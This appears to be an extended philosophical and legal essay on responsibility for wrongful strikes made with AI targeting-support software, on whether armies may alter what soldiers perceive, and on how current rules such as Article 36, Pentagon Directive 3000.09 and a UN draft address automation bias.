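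Devitt suggests protecting operators by having AI limit how much disturbing material each of them sees, or share it out across a team. She wants operators to be morally engaged, feeling responsible but not for more than their share. However, her proposal conflicts with Vallor's, because footage of the aftermath is feedback that shows operators when their judgement was wrong. An army that hides it to protect them may make their next mistake more likely.

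### Three operators and one wrong strike

Even an operator with good judgement can only judge what she sees. The argument that she is not to blame for a wrongful killing has three premises.

1. A person is to blame for a wrongful killing only if they knew, or should have known, the facts that made it wrong.
2. The system hid those facts from the operator.
3. The operator had no fair chance to find them.

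Suppose a drone films two men loading metal tubes onto a pickup. Software labels them "mortar team", and an operator approves a strike that kills both. The men were plumbers taking pipes to a clinic. Ten minutes of earlier video show them buying the pipes, but the software shows the operator only the clip that led to the label.

Mara sees the clip and the label. The army has told her the system passed its tests, and nobody has warned her that it makes mistakes. Tom sees the same screen, but his instructor told him 10% of the labels are wrong. Ines knows that labels can be wrong, and her screen has a button that opens the earlier video. She has ten free minutes but approves the strike without opening the video.

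| | Mara | Tom | Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should have known? | No | Not who the men were, but he knew the risk | Yes |
| Did the system hide the facts? | Yes | Yes, though not the chance of error | Only until she pressed a button |
| No fair chance to find out? | None | None, but he could refuse | She had one |
| To blame? | Probably not | Perhaps, for taking the risk | Yes, for not looking |

The first premise is hard to reject, since without it people would be to blame for facts that nobody could have discovered. But its wording matters. Devitt says that misinformed people cannot be blameworthy unless their own actions prevented them from being informed. Read strictly, that would excuse Ines, who did nothing to keep herself ignorant but didn't look. But Devitt also says that people can be liable for negligence, and "should have known" covers that case better.

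Mara has the best defence, but even hers is incomplete. Every adult knows that software makes mistakes, so she could have asked how often this one did. Her failure to ask counts less against her if her superiors would just have told her that the system was certified and to get on with it, because asking would then have made no difference. A junior operator may reasonably assume that somebody qualified has tested the equipment, as she does with her rifle. Her defence is equally strong whether the software misled her by accident or somebody designed it to get approvals, since she was ignorant either way, but in the second case the designer also deserves blame.

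Tom knew less about the two men than he needed to, but nobody deceived him about the risk. If he is to blame, it is for accepting a one-in-ten chance of killing the wrong people. Devitt would call that recklessness if Tom foresaw the harm and did nothing to prevent it. He could have asked for another source or refused. If he approves 44 such nominations and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁴⁴, or about 99%, so he can't say afterwards that he never expected a mistake.

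His defence is that the army decided 90% was good enough, and that a soldier can't reconsider the policy for every file. This argument has some merit, particularly if a refusal could leave his own side under mortar fire. The figure may also have misled him. Suppose that 15 of every 100 labels concern people carrying tubes, and that six of those are wrong, while only four of the other 85 are. The overall error rate is 10%, as his instructor said, but for people carrying tubes, like the men on his screen, it is 40%. Telling operators the average is better than telling them nothing, but it can give them false confidence about the cases that need checking.

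Ines fails the third premise if she had a fair chance to look, and having a button to press is not enough to make the chance fair. If she had to review 200 files in an eight-hour shift, and each video lasted four minutes, watching them all would take more than 13 hours. A superior who then blamed her for missing one would be blaming her for the workload. The case against her would also be weaker if a green tick beside the label read "video reviewed" when only the same software had reviewed it. In the story, however, she had the time and a reason to look, and nothing discouraged her.

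Ines might still complain that a colleague skipped the same check and happened to kill two real mortarmen. He was just as careless, but nobody will investigate him. Philosophers call this moral luck. Their equal carelessness is a good reason to discipline him too, but it does little to excuse her.

### Commanders, designers and the state

Even if Mara is innocent, others may be guilty. Somebody decided that the software should show one clip and discard the other ten minutes. Somebody else accepted the system without finding out how often it mistook pipes for mortars, or knew and didn't tell her.

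The commander is the most obvious person to hold responsible, because he decides how operators use the system and how long they have. Filler compares him to the captain of a ship, who answers for a negligent collision even if she was asleep when it happened. He thinks acting on an algorithm's output without questioning it is ethically no different from ordering fire on an unverified report. He also warns against a "moral car wash", in which scores and validation procedures let leaders experience a killing as technically authorised instead of as their own decision. The comparison is a little too simple, because a captain has trained for years to understand a ship, while a commander may have had only an afternoon's briefing on the software. His lack of training excuses him only if he could not have asked for more of it.

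Designers are harder to hold to account. Devitt cites Helen Nissenbaum, who identified the main obstacles in 1996: many people contribute to a program, everyone expects software to have bugs, people blame the computer, and companies own software without accepting liability for it. None of these shows that designers are innocent. An engineer who chose the label "mortar team" for a weak match made a specific choice, and a reasonable colleague could have foreseen how operators would read it. If the army received an honest account of the system's limits and ignored it, the army bears more of the blame.

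The procuring state decides what to buy, what tests to require and how many reviewers to employ. Devitt draws here on Neta Crawford, who argues that many of the civilian deaths that armies call accidental are systemic, meaning that rules, procedures and training regularly produce them. If one targeting system kills plumbers five times in a year, it makes little sense to investigate the deaths as five separate lapses by five operators.

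Blaming one of these people more doesn't require blaming another less. A designer who hid the error rate may be fully to blame for doing so, without making Ines any less careless.

### The nearest human

In practice, when an automated system fails, blame often falls on the human operator, even if they had only limited control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the operator similarly protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame.

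Devitt applies the idea to war. Armies often attribute the killing of civilians to "bad apples", soldiers who meant to do it, or "mad apples", soldiers who had broken down. She adds "cooked apples", conscientious people whose institution has put them in situations where they can hardly act well. They may take the blame for systems that others built, or blame themselves and suffer moral injury. Some become "extreme moral witnesses", who feel the humanity of the people they target so intensely that harming those people violates their own beliefs.

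Her main example is a civilian case from 2018, when an experimental self-driving Uber car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her and sounded an alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had made the safety settings less sensitive because they gave too many warnings, and had cut the crew in each car from two people to one. The remaining test driver was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation, so Devitt is wrong to write that a judge found her solely liable. The case still fits the pattern Elish describes, but the driver was partly to blame because, like Ines, she could have looked. Uber was at fault for relying on constant attention from someone working alone, when researchers have known since the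 Second World War that people who monitor a quiet screen stop noticing things.

Devitt's military example is the American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, which killed 42 people. The army punished twelve of the sixteen personnel involved, mostly with reprimands, removal from command, retraining and similar measures. Devitt says that nobody at a higher level took responsibility for the systems that led to the attack. But the twelve included a general, as well as the aircrew and the special forces team on the ground, so some of the blame did reach higher ranks. It is more telling that the charity asked who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible and never got an answer.

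A safer interface can create the same problem. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes a dilemma for designers who let software disable the options it classifies as unsafe. The restriction may prevent accidents, but it also weakens the link between the overseer's choices and the result, and in the extreme case she serves only as a scapegoat. An army that wants a human overseer to take responsibility therefore has to leave some decisions to her.

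### The responsibility gap and its critics

The crumple zone puts too much blame on one person, but other philosophers worry that there may be nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that if a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to predict what it will do, and so have too little control to be responsible for it. Robert Sparrow applied the argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that it would be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, and meaningless to blame the machine. He thought a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

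With decision-support systems, a person approves every attack, but that may not close the gap. Drinkall notes the worry that when people and AI work as a team, agency may be so spread out that it's unclear who is responsible. Mara's case shows how this could happen. A person does approve the strike, but based on a false picture, and the people who produced that picture didn't approve the strike.

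Filler denies that the technology itself creates a gap in responsibility. He thinks institutions create one, deliberately or through negligence. He argues that weapons have never had intentions, that human decisions under stress have always been opaque, and that software can at least record what the operator saw and which options she rejected. He adds that this record does not amount to accountability, because a person still has to answer for what it shows. If nobody can foresee how a system will behave in a given place, whoever sends it there is culpable for that decision. Other critics point out that civilian life already contains harms for which nobody is fully responsible, and argue that it is more sensible to reduce their number than to demand that there be none.

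Filler's argument works for the plumbers. It was enough to foresee that the software would sometimes mistake tubes for weapons, even if nobody could predict this particular error, and a few days of testing with ordinary pipes would have revealed the problem. The argument works less well for a mistake that any reasonable test would have missed. In that case, the commander took a justified risk and was unlucky, and blaming him would only make him a more senior crumple zone. War has always produced genuine accidents, but Crawford's work suggests a risk that armies will put far too many deaths in that category.

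### Mistakes and commanders under the Rome Statute

Criminal law excuses the individual more readily than the moral argument does. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Article 30 generally requires intent and knowledge. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility "only if it negates the mental element required by the crime".

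The wording helps all three operators, although it sounds strict. Each believed that the men were a mortar team, so none of them intended to attack civilians. The article does not require the mistake to be reasonable, so it protects Ines, who was careless, as well as Mara. For attacks that cause excessive civilian harm, the Elements of Crimes, the court's official guide for judges, requires them to assess the attacker's judgement using the information available to the attacker at the time. An operator whose display hides the children in a courtyard may therefore not be guilty of this crime.

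Tom is the least safe from prosecution because he knew the risk. The Red Cross's official commentary on Additional Protocol I treats recklessness, but not ordinary negligence, as enough for the protocol's gravest offences against civilians. The Rome Statute seems to require more. Under Article 30, a person must at least be aware that a result will occur in the ordinary course of events, and a 10% chance is well below that threshold. A prosecutor could argue that Tom knew some civilians would die across hundreds of approvals, but would still have to show that Tom intended to attack civilians, not just that he tolerated errors. Güneysu expects the opacity of autonomous weapons to make a guilty mind so hard to prove that impunity is likely. Software that records what the operator saw could make proof easier.

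Commanders face a stricter test under Article 28, which makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under his effective control if he knew or should have known of them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. The words "should have known" would cover a commander who never asked about the error rate. But the article applies only if his forces committed a crime, so if Mara's honest mistake means that she committed none, he cannot be held responsible under it.

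A commander who deliberately used a false display to make Mara kill civilians would be liable under Article 25, which covers a person who commits a crime through someone else, whether or not that other person is criminally responsible. The case is harder if the commander was merely careless in buying or deploying the system. National military law can punish both him and Ines for negligence or dereliction of duty, and the law of armed conflict does not prevent this. National law is usually the more realistic route for the United States and Israel, which have not joined the court, although the court claims jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza.

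Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state that is party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces and, where the case demands it, liable to pay compensation for violations. This does not require proof that anyone had a guilty mind. If the army could feasibly have tested the software on pipes, or given Mara the earlier video, it may have breached its duty to verify the target. The state could then owe compensation for the plumbers' deaths even if no court could convict anyone of killing them.

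## Whether an army may shape its own soldiers' perception

A commander who uses a false display to make his operators kill civilians commits a crime. It is harder to say whether an army may alter what its own soldiers see for better reasons, such as keeping them calm under fire or sparing them the sight of a man's face before they shoot him. An army also shapes a soldier's perception when it marks hospitals on her display, and few people would object to that.

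### Orders that a soldier must refuse

The main argument against altering what soldiers see starts from their duty to disobey some orders.

1. Soldiers must refuse manifestly unlawful orders.
2. To refuse such an order, a soldier needs access to the facts that make it unlawful.
3. An army that hides those facts keeps the duty in place but removes the means of fulfilling it.
4. It therefore wrongs its soldiers as well as the people they attack.

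Bassok (2016) explains in *Missing in Action* that in many countries a soldier who breaks the law on a superior's orders has a defence in court, unless the order was manifestly unlawful. Article 33 of the Rome Statute contains a similar rule for war crimes. Courts and scholars have understood "manifestly" to mean either that an ordinary person could tell the order is illegal or that the order is morally repulsive. If a major orders his driver to break the speed limit by 10 mph to get back to base for a routine activity, the order is manifestly unlawful only in the first sense.

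The best-known statement of the second view comes from an Israeli court, which wrote that such an order should fly like a black flag, with an "unlawfulness piercing the eye and revolting the heart". The court was trying border policemen in 1957–58 for a massacre in the village of Kafr Qasim. According to *Black flag at a crossroads*, a history of the trial, the case established the doctrine of the manifestly unlawful order in Israeli military law.

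In October 1956, Major Shmuel Melinki ordered his officers to kill anyone who broke an unusually early curfew in Arab villages inside Israel. His men massacred villagers in only one of the eight villages, where by Bassok's count they killed 43 people, including women and children. Some of the other officers had changed the order before the curfew began. Sergeant Lampert passed the order on to his men, but when he met a fourteen-year-old shepherd and an old man with a wagon, he let them go home. Captain Levi told the court that the order had seemed "OK and logical" in the briefing room but was hard for him once he saw the situation with his own eyes.

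Levi testified that even an order to shoot villagers for coming home late seemed acceptable to him until he saw them, which supports the second premise. But the men who carried out the massacre could also see their victims, and the minority judge thought the other villages escaped because of circumstances such as better roads and residents who obeyed the curfew more readily.

### Objections to the argument

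One objection to the first premise is that lawyers are better at recognising unlawful orders than soldiers are. Revulsion is an unreliable guide to the law. Bassok cites five stories that the philosopher Michael Walzer collected from war memoirs, in which a soldier has in his sights an enemy who is bathing, smoking or wandering about. The law permits the shot, but the soldier often cannot bring himself to take it.

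But lawyers also make mistakes. Israeli soldiers used an "early warning procedure", in which they asked a Palestinian to go to his neighbour's house and tell a wanted man inside to come out. They did this hundreds of times, with the approval of the military's lawyers and the attorney general, before the Supreme Court ruled it illegal in 2005. A soldier who thought it wrong to endanger the neighbour would have been right, despite the lawyers' approval. Bassok also worries that legal approval makes soldiers less likely to ask whether what they are doing is wrong, because somebody better qualified has already answered the question.

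The second premise is about access to facts, not eyesight, so it applies even to orders that are unlawful as soon as one reads them. In January 2003, a junior Israeli intelligence officer refused to send the information that would have launched a helicopter attack on a building he never saw. He refused because his superiors had ordered him to report when people were entering it and had told him that the aim was to cause as many casualties as possible. If they had asked for the times without giving the reason, he might well have sent them.

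The army moved him to an administrative post. The head of his unit then told the rest that none of them could refuse an order on the grounds that it was illegal, because military intelligence was not directly involved in hurting Palestinians. By that reasoning, an analyst who nominates a target would never have a duty to refuse, no matter how much she knew about it.

A more serious difficulty is that soldiers often don't know what they are shooting at. Walzer observes that commanders don't tell artillery crews and pilots what their targets are, but assure them that the targets are legitimate. He blames the commanders for this rather than the crews who accept it. If such secrecy is acceptable, the argument seems to demand too much, because a gunner who fires at coordinates has no access to the facts either.

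But the gunner knows that he cannot see the target and is relying on someone else. A soldier whose headset disguises people believes she has checked for herself. Bassok cites an account of Israeli practice in which a pilot may rely on the operations centre unless he sees something that raises doubt about the target. Under this rule, the pilot can know less than his superiors but can still notice when what he sees contradicts what they told him. A filter that hid children would remove that safeguard without his noticing. The second premise should therefore say that a soldier needs either the facts or good reason to trust someone who has them, and that nobody may falsify what she can see for herself.

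Armies also condition recruits to kill, as the US Army did when it changed its practice targets and vocabulary. This training is a precedent for software with the same effect only if the training is itself permissible. Cutright (2021), a US Army lieutenant colonel writing about military ethics in general, argues in *Empathy and Jus in bello* that soldiers who learn rules without learning what the fighting is for can come to believe that their purpose is to kill, and that dehumanising the enemy makes this belief easier to maintain. If he is right, some existing training is wrong too, and is no precedent for a filter.

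Condemning all conditioning would be absurd, however. A recruit who drills until he can reload under fire keeps everything he needs to refuse an order. But drill that teaches him to shoot before looking at who is there takes away some of what he needs, so the argument applies to it as much as to a headset.

A lawyer might rightly object to the third premise on the ground that hiding the facts from a soldier removes her duty to refuse, rather than leaving her with a duty she cannot fulfil. An order is manifestly unlawful only if a reasonable soldier in her position would recognise it as such, so the duty does not arise if her display shows a rocket crew where there is really a family. This probably clears her. But the duty exists largely to protect people like that family, and an army that hides them from her removes that protection without any soldier breaching the duty.

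Although she is innocent, the army has wronged her by using her to kill people she would have spared, and she may suffer for it once she finds out. Ignorance can also be convenient for her superiors. According to Just Security, after past targeted killings in which innocent civilians died, Israeli commanders denied having known that the attacks would kill them.

With the change to its second premise, the argument holds against these objections, but it applies only to facts that bear on whether an order is lawful. It does not rule out an army muffling the noise of its own guns or showing soldiers more of the truth than they would otherwise see.

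### Calming and sparing soldiers

Even without software, fear, exhaustion and expectation distort what soldiers perceive. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, misread a correct display while under great stress. If an army could steady a frightened soldier enough for her to notice that a man has raised his hands, it would be helping her use her own judgement.

In *Can a Soldier Say No to an Enhancing Intervention?*, Latheef and Henschke (2020) make a similar case for devices that read or stimulate the brain. They understand autonomy as acting for reasons that are one's own, not products of manipulation or distorting external forces. Better attention, vigilance and memory could increase a soldier's autonomy in this sense, particularly under stress. A filter that disguised the people she saw would reduce it, even if it made her calmer and quicker.

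The evidence that such devices work is mixed. In a laboratory, one headset that passes a weak current through the scalp made people more accurate at mental tasks but not faster. Latheef and Henschke also cite a study in which another commercial headset impaired working memory. Electrical stimulation can also make people take more risks. That might help a soldier cross a street under fire, but it could be disastrous when she has to decide whether a figure in a doorway is a threat.

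The other reason for shaping what soldiers perceive is compassion. Cutright's *Empathy's Role in Military Meaning* (2025) reports that people sometimes defend training that dulls moral awareness as a way to spare soldiers turmoil and doubt. Cutright compares this to blinding soldiers to protect them from the sun's glare. He argues that such training backfires, because many soldiers endure combat stoically and then break down when they reflect on it later.

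This is a good argument against permanently numbing soldiers' feelings. It is less convincing against a temporary filter, since armies already give soldiers sunglasses, which also change what they see temporarily. A filter might reduce a soldier's distress or only postpone it until the soldier learned what the filter had hidden. The cases Cutright discusses cannot show which, because those soldiers saw what they did.

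### Displays that protect other people

The case for shaping soldiers' perception is strongest when it protects people the soldiers might otherwise kill. *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), by Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, is a well-known attempt to build such protection into software. It starts from the hypothesis that robots can behave more ethically on the battlefield than humans currently do.

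Route Fifty's *The ethics of robot warriors* (2008) describes how he first defined the set of all lethal responses a robot could produce, then formulated ethical constraints on them based on the Geneva Conventions. His "ethical governor" is a component that checks every lethal action the robot proposes before it can carry it out. As Communications of the ACM describes it, the governor asks whether humans have given the robot an obligation to engage the target, and whether any prohibition applies. If *O* is the number of obligations that apply and *F* the number of prohibitions the attack would violate, the robot may fire only if

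*O* ≥ 1 and *F* = 0.

A single prohibition therefore outweighs any number of obligations. A separate component, the responsibility advisor, includes an override that lets a human stop the robot.

Arkin designed the governor for robots, but a targeting display could run the same check on a human's decision. It could have warned Mara, the operator in the earlier example, about the clinic next to the pickup before she approved the strike. But it would not have corrected the mistake about the two plumbers, because the software had already labelled their pipes as mortars. The governor would have found an obligation to strike and, unless the clinic was close enough to trigger a prohibition, no reason to stop. Such a check can protect people from an operator's anger or haste, but it depends on the same perception as the rest of the system.

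In *AI in Weapons*, Scholz and Galliott propose a less ambitious system, which they call minimally-just AI. It would avert attacks on protected symbols, protected sites and people who signal surrender. Unlike Arkin's governor, it would not have to judge whether an attack was permissible in every respect. A red cross on a roof has a standard shape, so recognising it is much easier than deciding whether a man in ordinary clothes is a fighter.

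Surrender is harder to recognise than a red cross. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* reports critics' doubts that machines can tell people who are out of the fight from those whom soldiers may attack, but objects that the critics treat reliability as one simple measure. Both sides have a point, since the same software might recognise nearly every red cross but miss half the people who surrender.

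Galliott and Scholz, in an article published by the US Air Force's Air University, consider the objections that enemies can fool machine learning and that fighters can fake protected signs. They conclude that the moral case for software that recognises these signs still stands. The harm a fake does depends on how the software responds to it. Suppose an enemy paints a red cross on an ammunition store. If the software blocks the attack, the army loses a legitimate target and may be tempted to turn the software off. If it only draws attention to the cross, the soldier can look for other evidence of what the building is, but she can also ignore the cross on a real hospital.

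Software that marks protected sites could also make soldiers look less carefully for themselves. Suppose soldiers notice 70% of protected sites unaided and the software finds either 90% or 60% of them. If the software and the soldiers miss sites independently, soldiers who keep looking will overlook only the sites that both miss, which is 3% or 12% of the total. Soldiers who stop looking and rely on the software will overlook 10% or 40%, and 40% is more than the 30% they would have missed without it.

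| | Software finds 90% | Software finds 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers without the software miss | 30% | 30% |
| Soldiers who use it and keep looking miss | 3% | 12% |
| Soldiers who rely on it completely miss | 10% | 40% |

The better software protects more buildings even if soldiers depend on it completely, but the worse software helps only if they keep looking for themselves. If they stop, more hospitals are in danger than before.

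Other software could remind soldiers of the rules. *Exploring Enhanced Military Ethics and Legal Compliance through Automated Insights* (Lekea, Lekeas and Topalnakos, 2023) describes a pilot experiment with such reminders at the Hellenic Air Force Academy. In one game, players planned an operation and could consult a legal adviser. In the other, they had very little time to choose whom to shoot. The experiment was meant to test whether a wearable device could influence players by recommending an action or advising against it, and whether guidance from a human would affect them more. A warning that makes a soldier hold her fire could save a civilian's life even if it doesn't improve her judgment of the situation.

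Latheef and Henschke argue that soldiers may even have a duty to accept such help. If two weapons work equally well against the enemy, a soldier must use the one less likely to kill civilians, even if she is more comfortable with the other. By the same reasoning, she should accept an enhancement that improves her moral decisions. They add that this argument is much weaker if the improvement is uncertain or the enhancement has harmful side effects. A reliable hospital marker would meet their conditions much more easily than an electric current through the scalp, and a filter that only made killing less unpleasant would not meet them at all.

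### Whether soldiers can consent

An army might answer the argument from unlawful orders by asking soldiers for permission. Most of the relevant writing is about drugs and implants. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Soldier Enhancement* defines enhancement as a medical or biological intervention to the body, so its conclusions apply to an overlay only by analogy. *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (Moreno, Gross and colleagues, 2022) also covers augmented-reality devices, and warns of "potential affronts to cognitive liberty". Cognitive liberty is roughly a person's right to control her own mind, including the right to refuse technology that changes how she thinks. A headset that a soldier must wear and cannot correct seems to threaten that right even though nothing enters her body.

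Soldiers give up many liberties, such as choosing where they live, but their cognitive liberty has a special claim to protection because other people depend on it. An army that expects soldiers to recognise criminal orders cannot also claim unlimited authority over what they perceive.

It is hard to know whether a soldier's consent is free. Chatham House notes that the British government has a duty to let soldiers give voluntary and informed consent to medical procedures, but that the nature of the military makes this hard to achieve in full. Latheef and Henschke compare soldiers to prisoners in this respect. Soldiers face formal pressure from superiors and informal pressure from comrades, and they have little privacy in which to refuse. Military personnel have accepted experimental vaccines under pressure, some of which had lasting side effects.

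One answer is that soldiers give broad consent when they enlist. They know they will have to follow orders and perhaps die, so they have arguably agreed in advance to give up some later choices. Latheef and Henschke think this consent counts, particularly for devices that are temporary and do not enter the body. But it counts for much less with conscripts, or with recruits who joined because they were poor and had few alternatives. Latheef and Henschke also deny that any soldier entirely loses the right to refuse.

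Broad consent also has limits even when soldiers give it freely. A soldier cannot validly promise at enlistment to obey manifestly unlawful orders, because she cannot waive her duty to refuse them. Agreeing to let the army disguise the people she shoots would come close to making that promise.

Another problem is whether a soldier can consent to an effect she won't notice. People do this in medicine, where a patient agrees to an anaesthetic although she will be unaware of what happens next, and a volunteer in a drug trial agrees not to know whether her pill contains the drug. This is acceptable because someone tells them beforehand what could happen, someone else watches over them, and they can usually learn the details afterwards. An army could meet some of these conditions by telling soldiers that their displays may alter faces, appointing an independent monitor and keeping the original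 video.

The soldier would still be unable to withdraw her consent when it mattered, because she would not know the filter was working. Consent would also be a problem in testing, and Moreno and colleagues emphasise that armies have to experiment on soldiers before such technology enters service. If researchers tell volunteers exactly what the filter changes, the volunteers may make allowances for it, but without that information their consent is not fully informed. Researchers often solve this by explaining everything afterwards, which is fine after a simulation but too late after a real shooting.

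The effects may also outlast a soldier's service. Henschke, one of the two philosophers who compared soldiers to prisoners, argued in 2019 that the state has a duty of care to veterans it has enhanced, even when the enhancement is temporary. A veteran who knows that her headset altered faces could spend years wondering whom she shot, even if she wore it only on patrol. The army should let her see the original recording if she wants to.

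A soldier's consent, however free and informed, would cover only what the filter does to that soldier. Suppose a driver agrees to wear glasses that blur pedestrians because accidents upset her. Her consent may mean she has no complaint if the glasses give her headaches, but the pedestrians face a greater risk and never agreed to it. Civilians near a target are in the same position. Even an enemy fighter, who has accepted that soldiers may shoot at him, has not given up his right to surrender.

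### Three filters

The filter in "Men Against Fire" is easy to condemn because it falsifies what soldiers perceive, makes killing easier and is outside their control. A filter with only one or two of these faults is harder to judge.

| Filter | Truthful? | Effect on killing | Soldier's control | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a face after a lawful identification | Yes, if the soldier knows about it | Makes it easier | None | Direction of effect |
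| Exaggerates the presence of civilians | No | Makes it harder | None | Truthfulness |
| The soldier chose it and can switch it off | Yes | Depends on what it hides | Full | The soldier's control, if it affects only her |

In the first case, a soldier has correctly identified an enemy fighter, and her display then covers his face with a grey oval. She knows that the oval is not his face, so she is not deceived. His face was probably not what made him a lawful target. French and Jack defend coldness towards an enemy whom the soldier has already identified, which seems to support this filter.

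But a man who is a lawful target now may not be one in five seconds, if he drops his rifle or is too badly wounded to fight. Cutright says that even in the heat of combat, soldiers should stay alert to the possibility that the enemy will surrender, and a frightened face may be the first sign of it. Some identifications will also be wrong, and a soldier who sees the face of a twelve-year-old might realize the mistake. The filter hides these reasons to stop while stopping could still save the person targeted, so the army should not use it then.

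Software could remove the oval when it detected raised hands, but the man's life would then depend on whether it recognised his surrender. The army could also complain that soldiers who see faces sometimes spare enemies who later kill the soldiers' comrades. Those deaths matter, but although the law permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters, it does not require them to do so without reluctance. The objection to the filter does not apply to blurring faces in footage once the attack is over, although operators might then learn less from their mistakes.

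In the second case, the display invents civilians. The argument from unlawful orders does not apply here, because this deception would make soldiers refuse too many orders rather than too few. Someone who cares about civilians may reasonably ask why a lie that saves their lives is wrong.

One objection to showing soldiers imaginary civilians is that it may not save real ones. If the display puts an imaginary family in one building, the soldiers may attack another where there is a real family. A soldier under fire from a house with no children in it might also die because she believed there were children inside and didn't shoot back. Commanders cannot judge proportionality from invented numbers of civilians. And soldiers would eventually find out. Suppose the display marks children in 30 buildings, but only ten have children in them. Once soldiers know this, a mark means a one-in-three chance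 of children, and some who would have held their fire if they were sure a child was there will shoot anyway.

The filter is therefore wrong because it deceives soldiers, even though it is meant to protect people. It is also manipulation under this report's working definition. A lie might still be justified in an emergency, for example if an operator invents a family to stop an imminent massacre. But an army that builds the lie into every headset has to expect soldiers to discover it.

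An army that wants more restraint from its soldiers can get it without deceiving them. Some officers in 1956 prevented killings by changing Melinki's order, without inventing anything about the villagers. A display that estimates from phone signals how many people are in a building can give a range, such as "10 to 20 people, possibly more". It can also use a brighter colour to mark the places where children are likely to be. Both would shape what the soldier notices without telling her anything false.

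In the third case, the soldier has chosen the filter herself. Suppose it dims muzzle flashes and blurs the bodies of people who are already dead, and she can turn it off with a button on her rifle. If it affects only her own distress, her control over it is enough to make it permissible. But if everyone else in her squad uses the filter and her sergeant keeps asking why she doesn't, the button gives her little real control. She might also forget to turn the filter off when she is frightened, so it should turn itself off when something new appears that she needs to see.

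If the same button also hides the faces of people she may shoot, her control over it affects only whether the army has wronged her. The people in front of her are in as much danger as if the army had switched the filter on, and the reasons against the first filter apply again. She also becomes more like Ines, the operator who did not open the video, because she has chosen not to look.

It can be hard to tell whether a filter affects only the soldier who uses it. One that muted screams could also endanger others, because a scream can be the first sign that there are children in a house. A soldier could reasonably mute the screams on a recording afterwards, but not while her squad is still firing.

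## Rules and designs that protect the operator's judgement

An army that accepts that it should not hide relevant facts from its operators still needs rules that require it to disclose them and displays that make this possible. Most recent negotiations about AI in war have concerned weapons that attack without human involvement. Rules for such weapons only partly help an analyst who reads a ranked list and presses "approve", although several would suit her work well.

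### Whether existing rules cover software that only advises

The law on attacks applies whatever tools the attacker uses. An officer who approves a strike from a list must still do everything feasible to verify the target, and good software can make that duty more demanding. If one click would show her last month's satellite image of a building, looking at it is feasible and she has little excuse not to. This duty concerns particular attacks, while other rules cover how the system is designed and tested beforehand.

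| Rule | Legal force | Does it cover software that only advises? | What it offers against automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 of Additional Protocol I | Binds the protocol's parties | Disputed | A legal review before use |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Pentagon policy | Probably only as part of a weapon system | Understandable interfaces |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Not binding | Yes | Training |
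| UN experts' draft, December 2025 | Not binding | No | A general clause, plus testing, interfaces and training |

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Lawyers disagree about whether targeting software is a means or method of warfare. A program that picks 2,780 people out of 100,000 for an analyst to consider is part of how the army chooses whom to attack, so the stronger reading is that Article 36 covers it. One could argue that the program only supplies information, as a map does, but a map doesn't select people as possible targets.

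A review can still miss the danger if the lawyers examine only the software. In the earlier example of two target lists, loosening the threshold raised the share of wrong names from 35% to 61% without any change to the software. The reviewers would have to examine the system as the army intends to use it, including the threshold and the time allowed for each name, and review it again when either changed.

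The United States, Israel and Türkiye are not parties to the protocol, though the United States reviews weapons under its own policy. In a United Nations transcript from September 2026, Türkiye's delegate insisted that each state would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but this does not mean that a person must approve every attack. The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, in which the operator selects the target but software may find candidates, rank them and point them out. A weapon's interface must be "readily understandable to trained operators". This rule would help a gunner whose sight labels people, but probably not an analyst using Maven, because Maven produces lists in a headquarters and is not itself a weapon.

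The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy, an American initiative that dozens of states have endorsed, has the right scope, because the State Department's description of military AI includes decision-support systems. The declaration calls on states to train the people who use military AI or approve its use, partly to "mitigate the risk of automation bias". These are the right people to train, but training cannot help an analyst find evidence that is not shown on her screen.

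The European Union's AI Act, which does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military purposes, has the same weakness. It requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness is a poor remedy if a bad display or an impossible workload causes the bias.

### What states decided in Geneva

*Rolling text* (2025), the December draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), contains the most direct clause. It says that states should "implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias." It also asks for realistic testing, new reviews after significant modifications, understandable interfaces, and training in what the system cannot do.

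An army could apply nearly all of this to its targeting software, but the draft covers only weapons that can find, choose and attack a target without an operator stepping in. Its clause on automation bias therefore protects the people who supervise such a weapon, not an analyst who approves names one at a time. This gap comes from how states define the subject. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports the Red Cross's view that using AI for intelligence analysis does not necessarily make a system an autonomous weapon.

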